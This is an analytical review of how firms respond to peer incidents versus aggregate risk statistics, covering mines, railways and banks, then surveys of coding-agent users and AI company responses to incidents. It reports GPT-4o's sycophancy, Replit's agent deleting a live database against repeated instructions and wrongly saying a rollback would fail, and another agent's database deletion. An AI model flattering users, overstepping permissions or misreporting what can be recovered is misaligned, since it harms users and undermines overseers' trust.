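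Distance did seem to matter among mines that had not suffered the disaster. Productivity fell about as much at mines within 200 kilometres of a disaster as at mines in the same state. At 400 kilometres, many of the effects were no longer clear. Google searches for "mining accident" also tended to rise most in or near the affected state. Like Oster's study of whooping cough, though, this study can't show how mines responded to national figures.

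Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that the response cost about 2.7 times as much in lost productivity as the value of the deaths and injuries it prevented. If they overestimate the fall in deaths, the true ratio is higher. A strong reaction to a nearby disaster may therefore save lives at a higher cost than other ways of saving them.

### Rockets, railways and banks

Other researchers have asked whether organisations perform better after failures, usually without observing which precautions they adopted. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organisations that launch rockets. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail in later launches than those that had not.

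They also estimated that, after one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success. These percentages come from a statistical model in which the apparent benefit of past launches fades over time, not from direct measurements of knowledge.

NASA learned much less from a near miss than from a disaster. In 2002, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated only briefly. The same kind of damage destroyed Columbia in 2003, killing seven people, and the investigation that followed recommended 29 changes. Desai attributes the contrast to NASA treating the Atlantis flight as a success (*Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, University of Colorado Denver, 2010). This fits Dillon and Tinsley's experiments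 on near misses.

Whether a company learns from its peers may depend on its own safety record. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, analysed the accident costs of large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads benefited more from their own experience when their accident rate was close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railroads' experience when it was further from that level. Dahlin and Baum suggest that companies performing as expected refine what they already do, while others search more widely for ideas. A company whose safety record seems normal may therefore be slow to learn from an incident at another company.

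Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that US commercial banks were more likely to survive after failures and near-failures in their own local market than after those elsewhere. This was true whether the troubled institution was another bank or a thrift (a savings institution). Banks may have benefited partly by taking over a failed competitor's customers rather than by learning from its mistakes, but that would not easily explain why other banks' near-failures helped more than their failures did.

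The near-failure result also seems to conflict with evidence that near misses make people careless. One possible explanation is that a bank that almost fails is visibly in trouble and its competitors can see how it recovers, whereas a shuttle that lands safely after losing some foam looks like a success. Thrifts' near-failures and failures were about equally useful to banks, so the lesson may also depend on how similar the other institution is.

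### Why the evidence for learning may be too strong

People who study organisations from the inside tend to find less learning than these statistics suggest. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* discusses fieldwork by Tucker and Edmondson on hospital nurses, which found that hospitals were not learning from the problems and errors their staff met every day. Edmondson separately reports asking executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Staff who expect blame have a reason not to report failures, and others cannot learn from failures that go unreported.

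*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* suggests that a flaw in the usual statistical method explains part of the disagreement. Many studies use running totals of past successes and past failures to predict whether the next attempt will fail. The rocket study, the 2007 railway study and earlier research on airlines all used methods of this kind.

The problem would arise even in a series of 1,000 operations that each had a 1% chance of failure, whatever happened before. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of successes rises. Every such stretch ends in a failure, so more successes always appear to lead to failure. But the failure rate does not keep rising as successes accumulate across the whole series, so the fitted model offsets the apparent harm from successes with an apparent protective effect from past failures.

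In one random dataset of this kind, each past failure seemed to reduce the chance of another by about three percentage points, although the true chance was always 1%. Standard tests also make such results look more reliable than they are. They found a significant effect in about half of the random datasets, when they should find one in about 5%.

A better approach is to look at the next few attempts after each failure. When the researchers did this for liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failures. In some versions of the analysis, failure was more likely after an earlier failure, perhaps because some patients or teams faced higher risks than others.

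This is a good reason to put more weight on the press-release and coal-disaster studies, which don't estimate learning from running totals of successes and failures. They compare firms exposed to an event with similar firms, or with the same firms at other times. Rocket makers and railroads may still have learned something, since the researchers did not repeat each earlier study and additional controls can reduce the problem.

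### How companies forget

Evidence from drug companies covers changes in behaviour as well as results. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argue that a serious error makes a company focus on safety at the expense of other goals, until its attention drifts back to them. They developed the idea from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies. The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. These errors included safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings on labels and failures to win approval.

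After such an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The extra caution later declined. Some of the testing may not have been voluntary, because a company that fails to win approval for a drug may need another trial before reapplying. Still, the fall in patent applications suggests that safety work took attention away from developing new products.

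Haunschild and colleagues name several causes of forgetting, including staff turnover, new leadership, pressure from investors and long periods without an error. Turnover may matter in mining too. Madsen told BYU that 37% of mine employees leave each year. At that rate, if everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 10% of the people who were at a mine during a fatal accident would still be there five years later. The protective effect disappeared at about that point, although this doesn't show that turnover caused the decline. Homeowners' flood insurance coverage declined in a similar way, but a company can slow forgetting by writing the lesson into a rule that new staff must follow.

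### When everyone reacts to the same accident

A company that adopts a safety practice after a peer's accident may just be obeying a new law. Gowrisankaran and colleagues list several US mining laws that followed disasters. An explosion killed more than 100 miners in 1951, and Congress passed a safety law in 1952. Another law followed in 1969, a year after 78 miners died. A fire killed 91 in 1972, and a further law came in 1977. If a mine improved its ventilation in 1970, it might have done so because the deaths frightened its managers, because the law required it, or both.

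Timing can help separate these explanations. In Madsen's data, the effect of a fatal accident on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, which BYU attributes mainly to tighter regulation. A direct reaction to the news should come sooner. In the study by Gowrisankaran and colleagues, other mines in the state changed without extra inspections, but they may have faced other outside pressure, such as the threat of prosecution or requests from customers, investors or insurers.

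To find out what companies do on their own initiative, researchers would need records of the practices companies adopt before any new rule and without a customer or insurer demanding them. Few studies have such detailed records. Most measure accidents, violations or survival, which also depend on what regulators do.

In some industries, outside organisations may be responsible for much of the learning. *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines around the world between 1981 and 2011, found that organisations that act on the whole industry were a major cause of improvement. How quickly airlines learned from failures depended on how strongly and actively these organisations monitored them.

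No known study directly compares how firms respond to a peer's accident with how they respond to an industry statistic. The closest is probably *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025), which studies US freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. It considers four ways a railroad can learn: analysing its own accidents, copying another railroad's response to an accident, adopting recommendations that an outside agency makes after investigating a particular accident, and following rules that regulators write after studying accident patterns across the whole system.

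Dahlin and Baum found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own. This learning came largely through recommendations and regulation. Accident statistics could therefore improve safety even if railroad managers never read them, because regulators read them and changed the rules. But the finding doesn't show what managers would do if they read the statistics themselves and no regulator acted.

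## What software developers and deployers do after hearing of AI incidents

Software developers who have heard of incidents involving AI coding agents check their own agents less closely than those who haven't, according to a 2026 survey. We might have expected the opposite from the evidence on whooping cough and coal mines. However, we can't tell from the survey whether hearing about incidents changed anyone's behaviour.

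### More awareness, less checking

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They recruited them through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Coding agents often ask permission before they act, and the developer can review the request or simply approve it. The survey asked how often developers approved seven types of action without close review. These included reading passwords and other sensitive files, running destructive commands and changing the settings of live systems. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type.

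The survey also asked whether respondents knew of any security or privacy incidents, or concerning practices, involving agents. Nearly three quarters did.

| Respondents | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Aware of an incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Aware of none | 20 of 46 (43%) |

In the first group, 103 people often approved actions without close review and 44 did not, so the odds were about 2.3. The odds in the second group were about 0.8, or a third as high. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, and for where they had found the agents. After this adjustment, the odds ratio was 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could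 be quite small or very large.

More worried respondents weren't much more cautious either. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets (68%) or running unsafe commands (62%). More concerned respondents were more likely to follow some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details before giving an agent its instructions. The researchers found such a link in 11 of the 72 combinations of a concern and a habit that they tested. But in 80 tests, they found no link between any concern and greater use of any safeguard. With only 203 respondents, the survey could have missed weak links.

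Software developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved more actions without close review than others, for six of the seven types. These developers presumably know that mistakes can do serious harm, so ignorance of the danger probably doesn't explain the difference.

Counting safety practices can also be misleading. The most common safeguard in the survey, used by 63% of respondents, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. A rule that a person must approve every deletion gives little protection if that person approves without reading, but it would still count as adopted in a survey that covered only whether the rule existed.

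### Why this doesn't show that incidents make people careless

Wu and colleagues questioned each person once, so they can't tell whether people learned of an incident before or after forming their approval habits. Someone who approves an agent's requests without reading them is more likely to have it do something harmful, and will then know of an incident. This was less of a problem in Oster's study of whooping cough, which used yearly data.

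Something else could also affect both awareness and approval. Suppose that 100 software developers have jobs in which agents make constant requests, and another 100 have jobs in which they make few. In the busy group, 95% have heard of an incident and 85% often approve without close review. In the quiet group, the figures are 50% and 35%. Within each group, people who have heard of an incident behave exactly like those who haven't. Combining the groups gives:

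| | Number | Often approve without close review |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of an incident | 145 | 68% |
| Not aware | 55 | 40% |

This is almost the pattern in the survey, even though awareness has no effect in the example. The groups have to be very different to produce it, and adjusting for how much people use agents should remove part of any such difference. But two people who have both used an agent daily for a year can still do very different work with it. An unmeasured difference like this could even hide a small effect in the other direction, with incidents making people slightly more careful.

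Approving an agent's action without close review can be sensible when the action is familiar or harmless, and some people may check in other ways. In the survey, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Wu and colleagues also cite usage data from Anthropic, in which experienced users of its coding agent more often let it act without asking, but also interrupted it more often. Someone who has heard about a deleted database might reasonably decide to watch the agent at work instead of reading every request.

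All the answers are self-reported, and people who tick many boxes on one question may do so on another. The result held when the researchers left out 12 people who gave the same answer for all seven actions. Among respondents recruited through social media, however, the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Even a proven effect of awareness would tell us little about the effect of nearby incidents. The survey's awareness question covered both incidents and concerning practices, so a person who had seen an agent write a password into its code counted the same as one who had lost a database. The survey didn't record whether the event happened to the respondent, a similar team or a stranger, and it included no question about published failure rates.

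In another part of the survey, respondents said why they had stepped in while an agent was working and when they would like agents to pause and check with them. Of those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for, 59% wanted a pause when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. People seem to want protection against problems they have had themselves. But there was no such link for risky commands, which can do the most damage, and people who want an agent to pause may not set it up to do so.

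### Knowing about a danger and acting on it in time

People can understand a danger well and still not address it until late in their work. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software developers about security, including any occasions when AI-generated code had caused or hidden a security problem, and then watched 14 of them use a coding agent. Minutes after the interviews, none of the 14 mentioned security in their first instructions to the agent, and only two caught security problems that the task didn't mention. One of these problems was in a feature for editing user profiles, where the agent's code accepted whatever user ID came with the request, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile.

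Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI assistants lead people to look for security problems when they review code, if they have time, instead of thinking about security while writing it. The exercise may exaggerate this effect because nothing was at stake. One participant was satisfied with the agent's work but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it in his real job.

Another interview participant said he removed his agent's permission to change files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't intend. This safety practice followed trouble with his own agent, although the changes may have been annoying rather than harmful. Several others had invented their own precautions without guidance from their employers.

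A reminder at the right moment may work better than general awareness. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code from ChatGPT. Similarly, whooping cough outbreaks affected parents most in the year before their child started school. But the experiment didn't test incidents or statistics, so it doesn't show which of the two works better.

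The same gap appears among people who build software on AI models that others have trained. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of these developers, surveyed another 86 and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. In the survey, 96% said it was very or extremely important to check a model's training data before adopting the model. But only three of the 16 interviewees described examining the contents of datasets, while 14 described testing for failures later. The survey asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so the evidence that early checks are rare comes only from the interviews.

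Gao and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to a lack of concrete guidance, along with poor documentation and limited knowledge. If they are right, news of another incident may not much help someone who is already worried but doesn't know what to check.

Their study also allows a rough comparison between what people worry about and what goes wrong:

| Concern | Average importance, out of 5 | Share of 874 incidents |
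|---|---|---|
| Content of data used to adapt the model | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of the model's original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful or biased output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

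(An incident can appear in more than one row.) The three concerns that respondents rated highest account for few incidents, and the most common problems are near the bottom of the ratings. This doesn't show that people ignore incident statistics, because the ratings are close together and nothing indicates that respondents had seen the statistics. The database also relies heavily on news coverage, which tends to describe what users saw. If biased training data leads a model to reject good job applicants, the database will probably list the incident as biased output.

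### Organisations that use AI

The most useful survey of deployers would record whether each organisation had suffered an AI incident, which safeguards it had, and when it adopted them. No known survey from 2025 or 2026 reports all of this. The closest is an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey and the AI Index, a project at Stanford University. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment, and may have had reason to present their organisation's efforts favourably.

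Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents a survey in which 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same share as a year earlier, while the share without any policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%. The survey used the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which requires harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

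Organisations' own incidents probably explain little of this fall. If 8% had an incident and 24% of those had no policy beforehand, only about 2% of all organisations could have adopted one because of their own incident. Including the previous year's incidents would raise this to about 4%, still less than a third of the 13-point fall. The estimate would be too low if organisations without policies had more incidents than others, or if many incidents went unreported. It also assumes that the two years' samples were similar.

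The other adopters may have reacted to incidents elsewhere or to something else. Regulation is an obvious candidate, since 60% said the EU's data protection law influenced their responsible AI decisions and 43% named the EU's AI Act. Only 12% said none of the listed laws and standards had influenced them. As with mines and railways, outside pressure may explain much of what looks like learning from incidents.

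Organisations that have a policy also don't necessarily adopt safety practices. In the survey, 44% of organisations considered autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, the kind of failure that PocketOS suffered, a relevant risk, and 29% were actively reducing it. The gap was much smaller for inaccurate output, which 74% considered relevant and 71% were actively reducing.

Stanford HAI reports incidents and safeguards separately, so the results don't show whether the organisations that had incidents were the ones with more safeguards. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because an incident may lead an organisation to add safeguards, but safeguards may also prevent incidents. A quarter of respondents said that their policies had reduced the number of incidents. The two effects could cancel out. Only 40 organisations, 8% of the sample of 500, had incidents. The share of organisations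 with incidents that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%, but in a group of 40 that is a difference of four organisations.

The 8% figure depends on what counts as an incident. Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* reports that 95% of the companies it surveyed had experienced AI-related incidents in the past two years. Infosys sells AI services, so it has a commercial reason to make the problem look widespread, but definitions may explain part of the difference. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found inconsistencies in how organisations define, classify and report AI incidents. If 95% is closer to the truth, almost every new safeguard follows an incident at the organisation that adopts it, whether or not the incident influenced the decision.

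*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning and found that the number of defences an organisation had depended on its exposure to attacks, or on how likely the respondent thought it was to become a target. The survey is rare in measuring both experience and perceived probability. However, the probability was the respondent's own guess, not a published figure, and an earlier attack could easily have raised it. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so organisations with more defences may have been better at noticing attacks.

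The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers the cyber attacks that businesses, charities and educational institutions face, how they respond, and their security policies and processes. A similar survey on AI could establish whether incidents or safety practices came first if it covered the same organisations each year and collected dates for both.

### Experiments with incident reports

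Researchers can show people incident reports and observe what they do next, which avoids the problem of working out whether the report or the behaviour came first. The few known studies that tried this with AI incidents measured what people thought or planned to do, rather than what they did.

*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes an 80-minute class in which students on a graduate-level course explored the database. Each student read through a page of ten incidents and examined one closely, and teams then looked for an incident missing from the database. Thirty students answered questions before and after the class. Two thirds said the exercise had made them more motivated to take the course, and none said it had made them less motivated. After the class, more students chose safety or accountability as the most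 urgent value than before, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that this happened because the database contains many failures, such as self-driving car accidents, that often had no serious consequences for those responsible. If so, the students may have been judging by the examples they had just seen, as the availability heuristic would predict. But the study had no comparison group, so the class discussion or the wish to please an instructor could also have changed their answers. The students also had no AI system of their own, so the study could not test whether they would make one safer.

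A more recent study came closer to a real decision. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) asked 21 graduate students and researchers to choose or invent an AI product and draw a plan for assessing its risks. A tool then showed them past incidents relevant to the product. For each incident, it described how something similar might happen to the product, rated the likelihood, harm and urgency, and suggested precautions. Participants could then revise their plans.

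Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, feasibility and their own confidence. However, they were judging their own work after spending more time on it, and revising the plans without seeing any incidents might have had a similar effect. Tang and colleagues had no control group and didn't check whether anyone later took a precaution. Everyone saw the incidents and the numerical ratings together, so the study can't separate their effects. Those ratings were also estimates for the participant's own product, not aggregate risk figures. When asked which combination of features helped most, seven participants chose the imagined scenarios with the suggested precautions, and six chose everything together.

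The tool could still help with a later test. It scores how relevant an incident is to a product, so a researcher could use it to decide which events count as peer incidents for each team before anyone reacts to them. In the original version, a shared type of technology raised the score most, followed by a shared field of use. The researcher would need to check the scores first, because the tool was trained on an AI model's judgments of relevance, and software developers may judge similarity differently.

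## What AI companies changed after incidents, and what they changed without one

When an AI developer's own product fails in public, the company often announces within days what it will change. Unlike the surveys of software developers and deployers, these announcements have dates, so they can establish that a change followed an incident, though not that the incident was the only reason for it. Three recent cases have fairly complete records:

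| Company | Own incident | Immediate step | Longer-term change | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT update that flattered users, complete on 25 April 2025 | Return to the old version from 28 April | New rules for approving launches, announced on 2 May | Users' feedback |
| Replit | Agent's deletion of a customer's live database, July 2025 | Refund and an investigation | Separate databases for development and live use, under way by 20 July | The customer's public posts |
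| Waymo | Robotaxis in a closed stretch of freeway, 5 November 2026 | Pause in freeway rides in every market by 18 November | Recall filed on 19 November, before a fix was ready | State ban on 11 November |

### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

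Before the release, OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company's automated tests generally looked good, although none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who had the new model in a trial also seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results and launched the model.

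User ratings may also have contributed to the problem. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this change and several others together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

The results that OpenAI relied on described its own product, so they were not aggregate risk figures, but the case still shows something about how a company weighs numbers against individual observations. Before the incident, OpenAI gave good averages more weight than a few testers' unease. Afterwards, it committed to blocking a launch over such unease even when the averages looked good. This change was reasonable, because the user trial had measured whether people liked the model, which is a poor guide to whether it might harm them. It doesn't mean that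 OpenAI generally ignores statistics.

OpenAI's response broadened over a week. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dealt largely with the model itself, including its training and guardrails. The later statement also covered how the company approves launches. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy, a narrow change because they would mainly catch the same failure again. It also said that hallucination, deception and unreliability would become reasons to block a launch. That change is more general, since none of these was the problem that had just occurred.

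Most of these changes were still promises when OpenAI announced them. If the company later delayed a launch because of a model's behaviour, that would be better evidence that it was following the new rules. OpenAI did not mention any lawsuit or regulator when it explained the changes, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so it had strong commercial reasons to reassure them.

### A database that an agent could reach

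Replit made a more concrete change after its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. On 20 July 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that staff had worked over the weekend to start separating development databases from live ones, The Stack reported. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV, and said Replit was developing a mode in which users could plan changes with the agent without risking their code. The database separation was soon in beta testing, and Heise reported that it would reach all users within a few weeks. Replit's documentation still described the separation a year later.

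SaaStr called the shared database the biggest issue. The agent had direct access to live data during development, and it kept changing code even after eleven warnings in capital letters. Separate databases protect live data whether or not the agent follows instructions. Replit made the separation automatic, so its customers could benefit without hearing about the incident or worrying about it.

Replit is unlikely to have done this because it had just learned of the danger. Software companies commonly kept development and live data apart long before AI agents existed, and Lemkin's team had never imagined that theirs were in the same database. Replit began introducing the separation so quickly that it may already have been working on it. If so, the incident affected when the company made the change more than whether it did. Salience or fear of blame would explain this better than learning.

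Lemkin also recovered the lost data himself, Fortune reported, although the agent had told him a rollback would not work. The Stack described the affair as mostly a social media storm. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that people often relax after a near miss, but Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He was replying to a customer who had already complained publicly, which probably made it hard to treat the recovery as a success.

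Replit's fix did not protect people who used other companies' agents. Nine months later, an agent running on a different company's model and coding tool deleted PocketOS's live database. It is unclear whether PocketOS and its suppliers knew about the Replit incident, but knowing about it would have given them good reason to check whether their own agent could reach live data.

### When a lawsuit or a regulator comes first

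Some companies announced safety changes soon after a lawsuit but months after the death that led to it. In October 2024, a mother sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son eight months earlier. The company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. A year later, facing more lawsuits and questions from regulators, it said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI was sued over the death of a 16-year-old that April, and within about a week it announced parental controls for ChatGPT.

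A long delay after a death doesn't necessarily mean that a company was indifferent, because it may not have known about the death until the family sued. Character.AI's first response came about eight months after the death but almost immediately after the lawsuit, so the measured delay depends heavily on which date we count from.

Regulators can have a similar effect. In January 2026, xAI limited how its chatbot, Grok, could edit photos of real people. By then, people had used Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, and regulators in several countries were investigating. It is difficult to tell how much xAI was responding to the abuse itself and how much to the regulators.

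### Self-driving cars, where rates and accidents both exist

Self-driving car companies have unusually good statistics as well as highly publicised accidents, and they provide some of the clearest examples of how companies respond to a rival's failures. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber suspended its tests on public roads, and Toyota and Nvidia paused theirs, but Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, continued. Nvidia was more closely connected to the crash than most other companies because it supplied hardware for Uber's cars. Toyota said it was concerned about the emotional effect on its test drivers, which is different from deciding that its own cars were more dangerous than it had thought.

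In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company then stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Waymo again kept its driverless cars running. It could reasonably have argued that its cars used different software, so the accident may not have been a peer incident for Waymo.

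On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US Route 101, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

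Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. This pause is better evidence of Waymo's own judgement than the California pause, which was compulsory. The company may have thought its cars would make the same mistake at roadworks elsewhere. It may also have wanted to act before other regulators did, or to avoid having to explain another incident in a different state.

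A recall can be filed after the safety change it covers. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the fix. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the software update for the second recall on 6 November, before California imposed its ban. A researcher who used the recall date would place that change 13 days too late and might wrongly attribute it to the ban.

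### Fixes that didn't hold

Waymo had already tried once to stop its cars from entering freeway construction zones. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that marked ramps as closed. In June, Waymo told federal regulators about more than a dozen such cases. It gradually brought freeway rides back from late July, but the California regulator said its cars continued to enter construction zones.

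Waymo also updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after the update. Federal regulators are now investigating whether the fix failed, in an inquiry that covers nearly 3,000 vehicles.

Both updates would count as responses in a study that recorded only whether a company changed something after an incident, but neither seems to have solved the problem. Parents choose vaccines that have already been through trials, whereas a company responding to an AI incident often has to invent the protection and release it before there is much evidence that it works.

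### What Waymo's crash rates can and can't settle

Waymo's published crash rates were low throughout this period. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths.

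Waymo also publishes the number of crashes that each percentage represents, which makes it possible to work out roughly how many its cars had:

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

The first reduction is based on a large number of crashes, but the second is based on only about three. If the estimate for human drivers is right, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large improvement, but a few additional serious crashes could noticeably change the published figure.

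Other research suggests that Waymo's cars crash less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The data have limits, however, as Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so miles from earlier years may be weak evidence about the current system.

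More importantly, these rates barely measure the problem that led to the ban. Waymo said that the incidents on closed freeway lanes caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash rate would not include them. Most of Waymo's miles were also probably on other roads, because it began offering freeway rides in California only in November 2025. A car can drive through a closed lane many times before it hits a road worker. California may therefore have had good reason to act on a handful of near misses even if it fully accepted Waymo's statistics.

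Public reactions can be harder to justify. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic lights dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars handled more than 7,000 intersections without signals, but some stopped and waited for remote staff, who couldn't answer all the requests in time. Nobody was hurt, but videos of the stationary cars spread online and a city official called for a hearing. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers. Slotkin argues that tolerating these deaths while demanding perfection from machines leads to more deaths, because it delays safer technology. That may be true in general, but cars that block intersections during an emergency could also delay fire engines and ambulances, so the official had reason to call for a hearing.

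Waymo mainly uses its crash rates to argue that its cars are already safe. In September 2024 it launched a public page of crash data and reported 73% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (The Washington Times, 2024). Potter notes that the company has also relied on its safety record in earlier disputes. Waymo (2026) says its driving system must pass a formal safety review before it operates on public roads, and staff may well use crash rates in those reviews. But the changes Waymo announced in 2026 followed particular incidents, when its overall crash rates gave it no obvious reason to change anything.

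### Precautions without an incident

AI developers also take precautions against harms that haven't happened. Even before the GPT-4o sycophancy incident, OpenAI tested whether its most capable models could help people carry out severe cyberattacks or create biological weapons. No known biological attack involving an AI model had prompted this. Staff had also discussed sycophancy before the incident, but OpenAI had no launch test for it until afterwards.

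OpenAI therefore prepared for an engineered virus without having seen such a catastrophe, but tested for the more ordinary problem of flattery only after an incident. We would expect the opposite if companies took seriously only the risks they had experienced. OpenAI may have acted earlier on the virus because its release would be irreversible, whereas a flattering model could be withdrawn in about a day.

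AI developers check for catastrophic risks under safety frameworks, which are published policies that link a model's abilities to the protections it needs. A developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities and must add protections if the results reach a set level. Anthropic published one of the first frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in response to test results rather than an incident. It could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

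The UK government asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies before its international AI summit in November 2023, so companies had a political reason to write these frameworks even without an incident to respond to. The frameworks also leave a lot to the company's judgement, since the company usually chooses the tests and decides what the results mean.

In October 2026, the Chinese AI developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse. This was also a precaution rather than a response to an incident at Moonshot. But cyberattacks are common, and incidents at other organisations may have prompted the change, so this example is less clear than the checks for biological weapons.

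OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5.3-Codex to leave users' edits alone also followed test results, which are neither incidents nor aggregate risk figures. These cases are good evidence that AI developers don't always wait for harm, but much weaker evidence that they respond to industry-wide figures.

### Looking for a change that followed a statistic

In their statements about these incidents, OpenAI, Replit and Waymo did not attribute any new precaution to an aggregate risk figure or cite the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. The numbers OpenAI and Waymo relied on were reassuring ones about their own products. OpenAI launched the flattering model partly because of good results in a user trial, and Waymo cited its low crash rates in defence of its cars.

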